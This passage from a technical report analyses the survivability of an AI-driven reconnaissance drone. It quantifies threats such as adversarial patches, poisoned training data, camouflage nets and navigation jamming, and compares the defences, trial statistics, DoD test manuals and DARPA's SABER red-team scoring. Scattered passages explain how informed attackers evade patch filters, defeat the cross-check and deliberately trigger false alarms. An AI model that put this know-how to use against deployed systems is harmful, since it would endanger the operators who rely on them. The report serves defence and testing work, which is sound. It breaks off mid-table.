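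Numerical thresholds work well when testers can reproduce a threat often enough to count the failures, as they can with printed patterns, decoys and missing camera frames. Testers can't try every possible backdoor trigger, so a limit of "no more than a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor" would be impossible to verify. For backdoors, it makes more sense to require records of where every training image came from, controls on who can change the data, and a digital signature that reveals tampering with the finished model file. An inspector can check all of these, although none of them proves that the original images were clean.

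Requiring a specific feature also works when that feature closes an attack route completely. For example, the wire between the drone's camera and its computer keeps the images off the radio link. The buyer can verify the wire by inspection and doesn't need a threshold for lost radio frames.

An assurance argument, such as the British safety case, sets out evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It can combine trial results with inspections and explain why the designers believe their list of threats is complete, which no single test could show. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge whether it is convincing, and good writing can make thin evidence look better than it is. Barnett's briefing makes the same point: "Assurance ≠ Survivability". If the buyer can afford to run a trial, an argument is a poor substitute for it.

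The Cyber Survivability Endorsement already mixes these approaches. It leaves blanks for numerical limits, but it also requires approved encryption and, for the higher risk categories, a design with no single point of failure. Pitcher tells analysts that the process of choosing a risk category matters more than exactness.

A buyer of the example drone could combine them too. The contract could set the 16 per cent limit for patterns and decoys, require records for the training images, and ask for a written argument that no single attack defeats both the network and the cross-check. The present design would fail the last requirement, and this would be clear before any flight trial, because a camouflage net over a stationary column defeats both.

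## Choosing design measures and counting their costs

The owner's requirement limits the example drone's mission kills but lets the designer choose how to meet it. Some measures lower susceptibility and others lower vulnerability. All of them have drawbacks, and a few cause some missions to fail.

| Measure | What it makes less likely | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer emissions | The enemy finds the platform | Less contact with the operator |
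| Anti-jam antenna, authenticated navigation | The platform loses its satellite position or accepts a false one | Weight, space and power |
| Protected data and model files | The enemy has a usable attack | Slower updates |
| Training against patches, filters, certified defences | A delivered input causes a wrong output | Accuracy and computing time |
| Independent sensors, diverse models | One attack misleads everything on board | Weight, power and computing time |
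| Runtime monitors, fallback modes, fast recovery | A hit ends the mission | False alarms and more software to test |

### Quieter radios and better navigation

A platform that transmits less is harder to find by radio, but the enemy may have other ways to find it. In the drone's kill chain, an active enemy has a 0.6 chance of finding the drone or predicting its route. Suppose the enemy predicts the route on half of all missions and, on the other half, picks up the drone's radio one time in five. That gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Radio silence would then lower this chance only to 0.5, and would lower P_H from 0.06 to 0.05. Varying the route would probably help more. Silence also means that the operator can't redirect the drone, even where the link still works.

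An anti-jam antenna has several elements a short distance apart. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the electronics combine the outputs so that signals from that direction cancel. If this weakens the jammer a thousandfold (an illustrative figure), the drone can fly about 32 times closer to it before the receiver fails, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. A simple array of *n* elements can cancel at most *n* − 1 directions, so an enemy who knows the antenna has four elements can spread four jammers around the route. Satellite navigation signals have a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, and designers usually space the elements half a wavelength apart, so four elements in a square need a surface roughly 20 centimetres wide.

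Authenticated navigation adds a digital signature to the satellite's message, which lets the receiver reject forged messages. It does nothing against jamming. It may also fail against an enemy who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay, because the signature is still valid. Encrypted military signals are harder to imitate, but the receiver needs secret keys, so the owner has to plan for the capture of a drone that carries them.

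Alternative navigation replaces the satellite signal with sources that are harder for the enemy to interfere with. The example drone already navigates by camera and inertial sensors, which is why the camera is now the main route of attack. Neither a better antenna nor satellite signal authentication makes it harder to hide vehicles from that camera, but authentication does prevent one common-cause failure that begins with a false stored satellite position.

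### Protecting the model file

Before take-off, the drone can check a digital signature on the model file and refuse to load the file if it has been altered. Bryant recommends such checks for aircraft software but notes that they verify only that a system hasn't changed, "not that it is good". A network with a backdoor from poisoned training images would therefore pass the check.

He also suggests a physical switch that someone has to operate before the aircraft accepts new software. He prefers a separate, hard-wired switch, because an attacker can forge a message on the data bus. In a fleet of drones, a technician has to visit each one whenever the supplier retrains the network, so the switch slows down the defender as well as the attacker.

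Keeping the model secret lowers the chance that the enemy has a well-designed attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the model's weights and training data first, although their digital test found only a ten-point gap in accuracy between attackers with full knowledge of the model and those with none. They also tried scrambling the pixels of every image in a way the enemy couldn't easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the network's accuracy by 20 per cent, because image networks rely on neighbouring pixels staying together.

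### Training against patches

In adversarial training, the software repeatedly searches for the image change that most damages the network's answer, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the altered image right. According to *IPG* (2025), making a new patch at every training step is impractical for a detector because the patch could appear in so many places.

Accuracy on ordinary images can also fall. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, cite losses of up to 20 per cent in earlier work, and a 36 per cent drop in detection precision for one method. Their own adversarial training on a few hundred aerial images was unstable and gave poor results in every test.

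Their alternative, also called ARMOR, puts patches of random pixels on the cars in the training images so that the detector learns to tolerate something on the roof, and blacks out everything around the cars so that it doesn't rely on the surroundings. A final round of training mixes the original images back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out images reported many cars that weren't there.

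The main test used 843 images from a fixed camera above a side street. The figures below are the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Detectors usually report a car when this confidence is above 0.50.

| Test | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Patch designed with full knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |
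| Printed patch, designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| No patch, with motion blur | 0.95 | 0.65 |

This is a large improvement for a small loss on clear images, and the method needs no extra computing in flight. That matters for a drone because, as Chen and Chu point out, limited onboard computing forces aircraft to use lighter models, which are easier to attack. ARMOR also worked on a detector of only 5 megabytes, which kept a confidence of 0.68 against a patch designed on a larger model, compared with 0.55 after ordinary retraining.

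An informed attacker can still do better than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues varied how they designed the patch, the worst result for ARMOR was 0.48. They point out that this is better than any rival defence's result against the original attack, but it is also just below the usual reporting threshold. The printed patches came from an attacker who didn't know about the defence, so the study has no outdoor result against one who did.

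The loss under motion blur could matter more than the loss on clear images. At 20 metres a second, the example drone moves 4 centimetres during a 1/500-second exposure. For the generic camera from earlier (1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view), that movement causes less than one pixel of blur at a range of 120 metres. A 1/30-second exposure at dusk increases the blur to about nine pixels. A designer who adopts this kind of training should test it in poor light, even if the contract covers only daylight.

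### Filters that remove patches

A filter looks for a patch in the image and blanks it out before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences on 94,000 images of people, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The three best filters raised the detectors' average precision from 31 out of 100 without a defence to about 76.

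PAD, one of those three, took around 30 seconds per image, and the example drone would fly 600 metres in that time. It also tended to mistake people for patches in outdoor tests. Other filters are much faster. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a filter that lets the designer trade detection accuracy for speed. *PatchBlock* (2026) reports running times on small embedded computers, which are more useful to a drone designer than times from a laboratory machine.

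Patches that resemble natural images are harder to filter out but do less damage. Against one such patch, the detectors still scored 73 without any defence. The filter that performed best overall raised this to 81, while another lowered it to 68.

Attackers can bypass many filters if they know how the filter works and design their patch around it. For example, they can make the patch smoother if the filter looks for sharp changes between pixels. Zheng and colleagues found PAD among the hardest to bypass, because it relies on a large, complex model. Yet PAD did badly in the aerial tests of ARMOR, where no rival defence kept the average confidence above 0.48, even against a patch designed without knowledge of the defences. Evidently, a defence that works well for people photographed from the ground may not work well for car roofs seen from above.

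In the benchmark, the filter that located patches most accurately wasn't the one that best restored the detector's performance, so a buyer whose contract rewards finding patches could pay for the wrong product.

### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's output for a particular image. PatchCleanser, a well-known example, covers parts of the image with masks and compares the model's outputs.

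Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They used 36 square masks, arranged so that any patch of the permitted size would fit inside at least one. They ran the network on a clean image under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. The image is certified if the network labels it correctly every time.

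To prove this, suppose someone adds a patch to a certified image. At least one mask hides the patch completely, so the patched image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The network therefore labels it correctly, whatever second mask the software adds. If the network gives a wrong answer under some other mask, adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. The software accepts a dissenting answer only if it stays the same under every second mask, so it always ends with the correct label.

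This holds for any pattern in any position, even if the attacker knows everything about the network and the defence. But it covers only one square patch, of at most 2.4 per cent of the image. It excludes two patches, a larger patch, a camouflage net, a decoy, and any effect of the patch beyond its own edges, such as a reflection.

The certificate also applies only to images that passed the test, and the test requires a clean image and its true label. A drone in flight has neither, so it can't check whether its current image would have passed. The certificate therefore gives the designer a minimum accuracy for images like those in the test set.

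With an ordinary network, that minimum was 4.8 per cent. A mask big enough to hide a patch often also hid the digits on a speed-limit sign. After the researchers trained the network on masked images, the minimum rose to 60.0 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2 per cent for the undefended network to 93.7 per cent for the defended one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives a similar certified figure, 62.1 per cent, for PatchCleanser on everyday photographs with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

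The defended network was right 85.7 per cent of the time under an actual digital attack, but Saxena and colleagues aimed that attack at the undefended network rather than at the defence. The study therefore shows only that accuracy against the most damaging permitted patch lies between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent.

Masking is slow. If the example drone's network took 20 milliseconds per image, the maximum of 666 runs would take about 13 seconds. The limit on patch size is also a problem. A square roof patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 7 per cent of a picture cropped to show an area 4.5 metres on each side, nearly three times the permitted area. Allowing for larger patches would require larger masks, which would hide more of the vehicle.

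For detectors, which have to find objects as well as label them, certified defences perform worse than the best filters. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the two certified defences reached a precision of about 70 against a single patch, while the best filters exceeded 85. One of the certified defences also needed exponentially more computation as the number of patches increased.

Randomised smoothing, another certified approach, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Wang and colleagues call it impractical for detectors because it needs thousands of runs per frame. Its guarantee also covers small changes spread over the whole image, whereas a printed patch makes large changes in one area. In their aerial test, even a random pattern on the roof reduced its average confidence to 0.46.

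### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor lowers the risk if the attack doesn't affect it and the software gives its data enough weight to change the result. The first condition is often met because the sensors detect different things. For example, paint that hides a truck from a camera doesn't stop the truck's metal from reflecting radar. The risk that the software will give the second sensor too little weight is easy to underestimate.

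In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data, using eight kinds of interference for the camera, including blur and an extra lens, and three for the radar. Moderate interference with the camera alone severely degraded the programs' results, while interference with the radar had much less effect. The researchers attribute this to the programs' heavy reliance on the camera's dense images and to the filtering they apply to the sparser radar data.

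As a simplified example, suppose the software averages the two sensors' confidence, with a weight of 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar. Both normally report a vehicle with a confidence of 0.9. If a patch lowers the camera's confidence to 0.1, the average falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the software discards the detection even though the radar's confidence is still 0.9. Real programs usually combine intermediate results instead of final scores, but a large weight on one sensor has much the same effect.

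Comparing the sensors before combining them would reveal the conflict. In the example, a gap of 0.8 between the two figures is a strong sign that something is wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend such consistency checks, along with separate reliability estimates for each sensor and a way to keep operating when one fails.

Comparing two sensors doesn't help if the same deception fools both. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used one specially shaped object to attack a camera, lidar and radar together. RAND's argument that a patch can't fool a radar holds for a printed sheet, but not for every object an enemy could build.

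Timing is another shared weakness. The same survey reports that delaying the lidar data by one frame reduced the precision of 3D detection by 88.5 per cent. Each sensor's data were genuine and the error came from combining them, so a monitor that checked each sensor separately would not detect the error.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that most had examined one sensor at a time. They argue that the logic combining the sensors can itself become the point of failure. They simulated an attack that used both false infrared and false lidar signals, but did not test it physically, so it's hard to say how often an enemy could carry it out in the field. They also left drones out because drones often carry simpler sensors.

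For the example drone, a small radar would be more independent of visible-light sensing than a thermal camera would, since one printed patch has already fooled both visible-light and thermal detectors at once. But the radar would weigh more and emit signals that an enemy could detect, so added susceptibility could offset part of the reduction in vulnerability.

### Spare and diverse models

If the enemy steals a copy of the deployed model, the owner could replace it with another. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea that they call shelved models. The owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one, and keeps the rest as spares.

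Splitting the training data among several models weakened every one of them. In the test with tiny images, a single model trained on all the data was 18 per cent accurate under a black-box attack. Three models each trained on a third of the data were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under the same attack, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

The single model keeps 18 per cent if the enemy has no copy and 8 per cent if the enemy has one. The shelved models keep about 11 per cent in both cases, provided the owner notices the theft and switches in time. If the probability of theft is *t*, the single model keeps 18 − 10*t* per cent on average, which equals 11 when *t* is 0.7. Shelving would therefore be better only if the probability of theft were above roughly 0.7, which fits the researchers' advice.

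A spare with a different design, trained on all the data, looks a little more promising. In RAND's knowledge experiment, an attacker who had the training data but the wrong design left the network with 16 per cent accuracy instead of 10. Someone who used a stolen model to attack the spare would be in much the same position, so the protection from the two networks would be far from independent.

Running a model on the same image at several sizes is another form of diversity. A pattern that works at one size may fail at another, and a disagreement between the results can trigger an alarm. RAND's researchers thought a patch was extremely unlikely to work at every size, but didn't test this defence. An informed attacker would probably try to design a pattern with both coarse and fine detail. Using three image sizes takes up to three times the computing, which may mean fewer frames per second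 on a small drone.

### Monitors and recovery

A runtime monitor, such as the drone's cross-check, checks the component's output during the mission. A network can also contain its own monitor. Jatho developed classifiers with an additional answer, "none of the above", for inputs that fit no known class. Under a standard set of attacks on small images, the best version gave wrong answers at a lower rate than an ordinary classifier does on normal inputs. Such defences should be tested with attacks designed to overcome them, and Jatho then wrote 16 of these.

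For the drone, this kind of answer turns a wrong output into a missing one. If the cross-check catches every missing output, doing this for every wrong output would lower P_K|H from 0.18 to 0.10. It wouldn't necessarily lower P_H, since a missing output can still count as a hit.

After the monitor raises an alarm, the platform needs something to switch to. Bryant suggests that the basic backup software could run all the time, so that it could take over almost at once, without a 90-second reload. This would use power and computing capacity on every flight. The designer also has to prevent an attacker from overwriting the backup along with the original.

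Recovering from a printed-pattern attack takes much longer because someone has to retrain the network. RAND's researchers expect developing a countermeasure to take days to weeks and installing it to take only hours. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack and say this depends on luck and on how often people check.

That delay could easily be the longest. Suppose an active enemy hits the drone on 12 per cent of missions, and a person who examines the photographs afterwards always recognises the pattern. If someone examines the photographs from one mission in ten, the chance of discovery is 0.012 per mission, so discovery takes about 83 missions on average. Examining the photographs from every mission cuts this to about eight. The extra work adds no weight to the drone, but it takes more staff time.

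### What false alarms cost the drone

A cross-check sometimes raises an alarm when there has been no hit. The drone then enters its fallback mode, which fails 10 per cent of the time. P_K covers only kills that follow a hit, so it excludes these losses, but the owner still loses the report.

With a check that catches 85 per cent of hits, P_K is 0.06 × 0.16 = 0.0096, just inside the limit of 0.01. Suppose the check also triggers wrongly on 5 per cent of the missions without a hit:

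losses from false alarms = 0.94 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0047

total losses = 0.0096 + 0.0047 = 0.0143

The drone now exceeds the limit by more than 40 per cent. For it to stay within the limit, false alarms can contribute at most 0.0004, so the false-alarm rate must stay below 0.0004 / (0.94 × 0.10), or about 0.4 per cent of missions.

Catching more hits wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfect check would leave P_K at 0.006, and false alarms on 5 per cent of missions would bring the total to 0.0107. Each extra percentage point of false alarms cancels the benefit of about four points of catch rate, so making the check more sensitive can easily make the drone worse.

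A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per mission is a strict limit because the check runs many times during a flight. Suppose it compares two positions once a second for 20 minutes and raises an alarm whenever they differ by more than three standard deviations. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, each comparison would have a 0.27 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, and 96 per cent of missions would have at least one. Successive errors aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, though probably still far too high. The usual remedy is to require the difference to persist for several seconds, which delays detection of a real hit.

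Improving the fallback mode reduces both kinds of loss. If it failed 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, P_K would be about 0.0071 and false alarms would add 0.0024. The total of about 0.0094 would meet the limit, even with false alarms on 5 per cent of missions.

The value of the check also depends on how active the enemy is. With the original fallback and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the check saves more missions than it loses only if P_H is above about 1.4 per cent. On a quiet front, the owner would do better to switch it off. The fallback also has to be good enough to use often, because an enemy who learns how the check works could deliberately trigger it by causing small, harmless disagreements that send the drone into its weaker mode.

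### Comparing measures by cost

A fair comparison has to count the losses that a measure causes as well as those it prevents. It also has to allow for an enemy who changes methods. The following procedure does both:

1. Fix the baseline design, the mission and the list of attacks available to the enemy.
2. Reject any measure that breaks a hard limit, such as a radar too heavy for the drone to lift.
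3. Recalculate P_H and P_K|H for each remaining measure, against the attack that works best once the enemy knows about it.
4. Add the missions that the measure itself loses, for example through false alarms or shorter flights.
5. Divide the reduction in total losses by the cost, including testing and updates over the drone's life.
6. Adopt the best measure, recalculate the others from the new baseline, and repeat until the design meets the limit with some margin.

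If a measure causes no losses of its own, the fifth step gives the reduction in P_K per unit of cost. The table applies the procedure to the unprotected drone. One unit of cost is 1 per cent of the drone's price, and all costs and effects are illustrative. The cross-check has a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent.

| Measure | Total losses | Reduction | Cost | Reduction per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
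| None | 0.0300 | – | – | – |
| Retraining that lowers P_H to 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 2 | 0.0050 |
| Cross-check and fallback | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 5 | 0.0040 |
| Small radar that halves P_K\|H | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 20 | 0.0008 |
| Retraining, cross-check and fallback | 0.0068 | 0.0232 | 7 | 0.0033 |

Retraining reduces losses the most per unit of cost, but on its own it leaves them at twice the limit. The cross-check and fallback together bring losses down to the limit, with no margin. Once the drone has both, retraining reduces losses by only another 0.0032, or 0.0016 per unit of cost, about a third of what it achieves alone. It may still be worth adding, because it raises the permitted false-alarm rate from 0.4 per cent to about 3.7 per cent, which is much easier to achieve.

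Removing the AI component is also an option. As Bryant writes, "Something that isn't there can't be an attack pathway." Removal would always give the lowest P_K, but the drone would then have to fly every mission in what is now its fallback mode and lose at least 10 per cent of its reports, more than three times as many as the unprotected drone loses to attacks. The loss would probably be higher, since the inertial position would drift for the whole flight.

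Removal starts to make sense if P_H is above 0.2, or if the network also fails on about 7 per cent of missions without any enemy action. Even then, the cross-check would probably be a better choice against attacks. A designer can also remove just one function. The network could still navigate, and a person could examine the photographs after landing, if the commander can wait that long for the report. Because removal saves money, a benefit-to-cost ratio has no useful meaning, and the owner has to weigh the saving against the additional lost reports. Bryant warns that the saving is substantial only early in a programme, before the developer has built the component and designed the rest of the platform around it.

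## Testing whether the requirement is met

Retraining the network and adding the cross-check and fallback mode reduce the example drone's calculated losses to 0.0068 per mission, below the owner's limit of 0.01. On a real programme, several of the probabilities in such a calculation would be guesses. Trials can replace some of the guesses with measurements, but flights are expensive, and each one can show only what its set-up allows to happen. Testers therefore start with cheap tests of the network alone and work up to flights against people trying to defeat the drone.

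### From the bench to a free-playing red team

| Stage | What testers do | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Feed the network clean, altered and corrupted images | Last step of susceptibility: the output errs once an input has survived the sensor and filters |
| Model in the platform | Connect the real camera, computer and flight controller, then cause wrong and missing outputs | Whether inputs survive the sensor and filters, and how often the cross-check and fallback save the mission |
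| Simulation | Run many missions, with hits at different moments, heights and kinds of weather | Vulnerability in conditions too rare or dangerous to fly |
| Range trials | Fly against jammers, patterns, nets and decoys in known positions | Last two steps of susceptibility outdoors, and vulnerability to physical attacks |
| Free-playing red team | Let a team choose where, when and how to attack during realistic missions | Whether an enemy finds the drone and delivers the input in time, and P_K when an enemy is active |

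None of these stages measures the chance that a real enemy has a usable attack and is active. That figure still comes from intelligence.

Testers can run thousands of images an hour on the bench, so they should compare the many patterns, heights and kinds of light there. They should use video as well as single images so that they can count errors that last longer than the tolerance allows.

When testers use the assembled drone, how they cause a hit affects the result. The quickest method is to overwrite the network's output, for example by replacing a report of vehicles with a report of an empty road. But this leaves the camera's picture unchanged, so the movement check still detects the moving column and raises an alarm. A camouflage net over a stationary column would defeat both the network and the movement check. If real attacks defeat half of the checks that would otherwise have worked,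 overwriting the output gives a vulnerability of 0.18 when the true figure is 0.34. Testers therefore have to cause at least some of the hits through the camera lens.

Ten thousand simulated missions measure the simulated drone's loss rate precisely, but they don't show how closely it resembles the real drone. Simulation is more useful for choosing which conditions to test in flight. If it predicts that most losses occur at 60 metres in low sun, testers can fly the real drone in those conditions, and the result checks the simulation as well as the drone.

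Safety limits what testers can do on a range. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (Manual 5000.99, 2024) gives the example of satellite-navigation jamming that disturbs nearby airliners. Testers can partly avoid this by placing a weaker jammer closer to the drone, since a hundredth of the power at a tenth of the distance produces the same jamming-to-signal ratio. The ratios match at only one point, however, because the ratio changes faster as the drone flies past a nearby jammer. Disconnecting the satellite antenna would be safer still, and the drone would switch to its camera as intended, but this would never leave a false satellite position in the drone's memory, so the trial would miss that common-cause failure.

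Manual 5000.99 distinguishes cooperative tests, in which testers look for weaknesses openly, from adversarial tests, in which a team imitates the enemy while a trained unit carries out its mission. Cooperative tests find weaknesses more cheaply, but only adversarial tests show whether an enemy could reach those weaknesses in time.

A red team that is free to choose its methods also learns during the trial, so its success rate can rise. Suppose it stops 2 of the first 20 missions and 8 of the last 20. The average of 25 per cent describes neither period, and the later rate of 40 per cent is a better guide to an enemy who has had time to practise. The contract should specify before the trial which missions count.

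### How many trials it takes

If the true loss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a loss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test at 95 per cent confidence has to keep that chance at 5 per cent or less for a drone at the limit, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a drone just over the limit would pass the test no more than one time in twenty.

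Showing directly that P_K is at most 0.01 takes 299 missions without a loss. Testers can run fewer trials if they start each one further along the kill chain, where the requirement allows a larger share of trials to end in a loss.

| Each trial starts when | Highest loss rate allowed | Trials needed without a loss | What remains an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission begins, with or without an active enemy | 0.010 | 299 | Nothing |
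| The enemy is active | 0.020 | 149 | How often the enemy is active |
| The enemy has delivered a false input | 0.042 | 71 | Also how often the enemy finds the drone and delivers the input |
| A hit has occurred | 0.160 | 18 | All of susceptibility |

Each allowed rate is 0.01 divided by the probability of reaching that starting point: 0.5 for an active enemy, 0.24 for a delivered input and 0.06 for a hit, with the last result rounded down to the contract's 0.16. Each row requires fewer flights than the one before it but relies on more estimates. If the drone's true P_H were 0.12 instead of 0.06, a vulnerability of 0.16 would give a P_K of about 0.019, nearly twice the limit, and 18 flawless recoveries would not reveal the error.

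At the 90 per cent confidence that the drone's contract specifies, 14 hits without a loss would be enough. Either way, a design that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. A design with a true vulnerability of 0.05, less than a third of the limit, gets through 18 hits without a loss only about 40 per cent of the time (0.95 to the eighteenth power). Even with a perfect cross-check, the example drone would have a vulnerability of 0.10 because of its fallback mode, and would pass the 18-hit test only 15 per cent of the time.

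The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few kills. A drone with a vulnerability of 0.16 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing each test below.

| Kills allowed | Hits needed | Chance of passing if the true value is 0.05 | Chance of passing if it is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 28 | 59% | 22% |
| 2 | 38 | 70% | 25% |
| 5 | 63 | 91% | 39% |

Testers would need roughly 200 hits to give a drone with a vulnerability of 0.10 a four-in-five chance of passing. Improving the fallback mode may well cost less than flying such a trial.

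Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 18 hits, see one kill and then decide to continue to 28, the probability that a drone at the limit passes rises to about 7 per cent.

The contract sets separate limits for printed patterns, repainting, nets and decoys, so each needs its own test. With 18 hits and no kills allowed in each test, the trial would need 72 hits, and a drone with a vulnerability of 0.05 to each kind of attack would pass all four tests only 2.5 per cent of the time. With 63 hits and five kills allowed in each, the same drone would pass all four about 67 per cent of the time, but the trial would need 252 hits.

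Hits also take many deliveries to obtain. If a quarter of delivered false inputs cause a hit, 18 hits take an average of 72 deliveries. If retraining cuts that share to 5 per cent, they take 360. Improving the network's resistance to attack therefore makes it slower to test what happens when the network fails. Overwriting the network's output avoids this delay but misses some common-cause failures.

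The formula's assumption of independence is the easiest to break. At 20 missions a day, 299 missions take 15 days. If a cause of loss, such as a certain light, would affect every flight that day, the testers have 15 independent results rather than 299. Fifteen days without a loss show only that the cause is present on less than about 18 per cent of days. Spreading the same number of flights over more days and sites costs more but gives much better evidence.

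### Why one attack says little about another

These sample sizes apply only to attacks like those in the trial. An enemy doesn't draw attacks at random from the testers' list, and a platform can withstand one attack and fail against another, as the simulated car did with the stop signs.

Suppose 2 per cent of hits by printed patterns end the drone's mission, compared with 50 per cent of hits by nets over stationary columns. The drone passes a trial with 18 pattern hits about 70 per cent of the time. If one of those hits is replaced with a net hit, it still passes about 35 per cent of the time. An enemy who learns that nets work better will use only nets, and half of their hits will end the mission.

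It helps to group attacks by the protections they defeat and run a series of trials for each group. For the drone, one group would fool the network but leave the vehicles' movement visible, another would hide the vehicles from both the network and the movement check, and a third would corrupt the stored satellite position. Ten kinds of printed pattern might all fall into one group, so more flights against patterns could leave the other groups untested. Deciding whether two attacks belong in the same group takes judgement, and a surprising result in a trial of either one is a reason to separate them.

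Manual 5000.99 calls for testers to represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. This is a sensible minimum, because the most likely attack on the drone may be a very cheap net, but a false report that no check catches may be the most dangerous.

### The American test manuals

US policy separates developmental testing, done to find faults while engineers can still change the design, from operational testing, done to evaluate a system in realistic use. The main document for operational testing of AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024. Under it, testers examine the model first as a standalone component and then as part of the system. Live-fire testing must include poisoning, evasion (giving the model deceptive input) and extraction of information.

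The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the model to a training set and tune it with a validation set. Developers and testers share a test set so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. Testers withhold the fourth set, the independent test set, from the developers. It has no examples in common with the other sets and includes unfamiliar and erroneous inputs as well as ordinary ones.

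Withholding this set prevents the contractor from training the network on the test patterns, but the protection weakens with use because developers learn a little about the hidden data from each reported score. Repeated testing also gives a poor design more chances to pass by luck. A drone at exactly 0.16 has a 4 per cent chance of passing the 18-hit test once, but about a 20 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps if testers keep adding examples that earlier scores could not have revealed.

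Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, as well as generative AI and other advanced types, until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore cover the example drone's network if it learned from labelled images, but not a drone that learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator. Manual 5000.99 would still apply to the latter as a weapon system. The exclusion appears to remain in force, since *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) list that records changes up to 10 July 2026, shows no amendment to either manual.

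Manual 5000.99 covers survivability against every kind of threat, from gunfire to cyber attack. It divides survivability into susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability, whereas P_K|H includes any recovery that comes in time to save the mission. An engineer who uses a vulnerability finding from a test conducted under the manual therefore has to check whether the crew had a chance to recover. The manual also requires teams to assess whether requirements are testable "with statistical confidence". A requirement that a drone simply be "robust" would fail that assessment.

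For jamming, testers must report the jamming-to-signal ratio at which an attack takes effect and how long it takes to do so. An analyst needs both numbers to work out where on a route a link will fail. Where live testing is too expensive or impractical, testers may use a "white card", a declaration that an event has happened, such as the enemy stealing a copy of the drone's network. The manual requires cyber testers to report every card, and an analyst should treat the result as conditional on the declared event, because the card in effect sets that event's probability to 1.

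Guidance on developmental testing followed in 2025. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists a guidebook on software testing from 27 January and one on AI-enabled systems from 27 February. On its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for this work describes the methods and tools as still emerging and says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

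The newest manual is the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), or Manual 5000.103, effective from 25 February 2026. It tells programmes to test, fix and test again throughout a system's life, using teams independent of the developers. Before a test, the team may search for malicious code and backdoors already in the system. Knowing that a component will fail is not an acceptable reason for the team to change its plan, so it cannot protect a good score that way.

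For AI, the manual lists poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and model extraction. These mostly concern how an enemy develops a usable attack or plants a weakness. The list doesn't include a printed pattern on a roof, and the manual states that cyber developmental testing does not replace survivability or operational testing.

### SABER's exercises and its score

Free-playing tests need a qualified red team, and none existed for AI when DARPA planned its SABER programme. According to Bastian, in March 2025 the department had no testing ground for combined physical, cyber and digital attacks, and none of its organisations had proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team. Manual 5000.99, by contrast, already relies on certified teams for cyber attacks and jamming.

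SABER's plan has two exercises with existing military systems. In one, a self-driving ground vehicle crosses increasingly difficult terrain to reach a goal. Its owners try to raise its average speed, and the red team tries to lower it by disturbing what the vehicle perceives. In the other, a rotary-wing drone has to complete reconnaissance or strike missions without human control, and the measure is its success rate. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Kitware announced its two-year contract only in May 2026, so much of the work may not have been done yet.

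Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C), with P = N / B

B is the system's performance without an attack, and N is its performance under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. The goal is for R to rise 40 per cent above its starting value by the fourth experiment. Bastian also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk.

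N is defined inconsistently across the two exercises. For the vehicle, it is the average speed under attack, which falls as attacks improve, while for the drone it is the mission failure rate, which rises. The figures below are illustrative and use equal weights, with T and C both set to 0.5.

| Exercise and attack | N | B | P | R | 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, moderate attack | 2 m/s | 5 m/s | 0.40 | 2.14 | 0.47 |
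| Vehicle, strong attack | 1 m/s | 5 m/s | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Drone, moderate attack | 40% failure | 80% success | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
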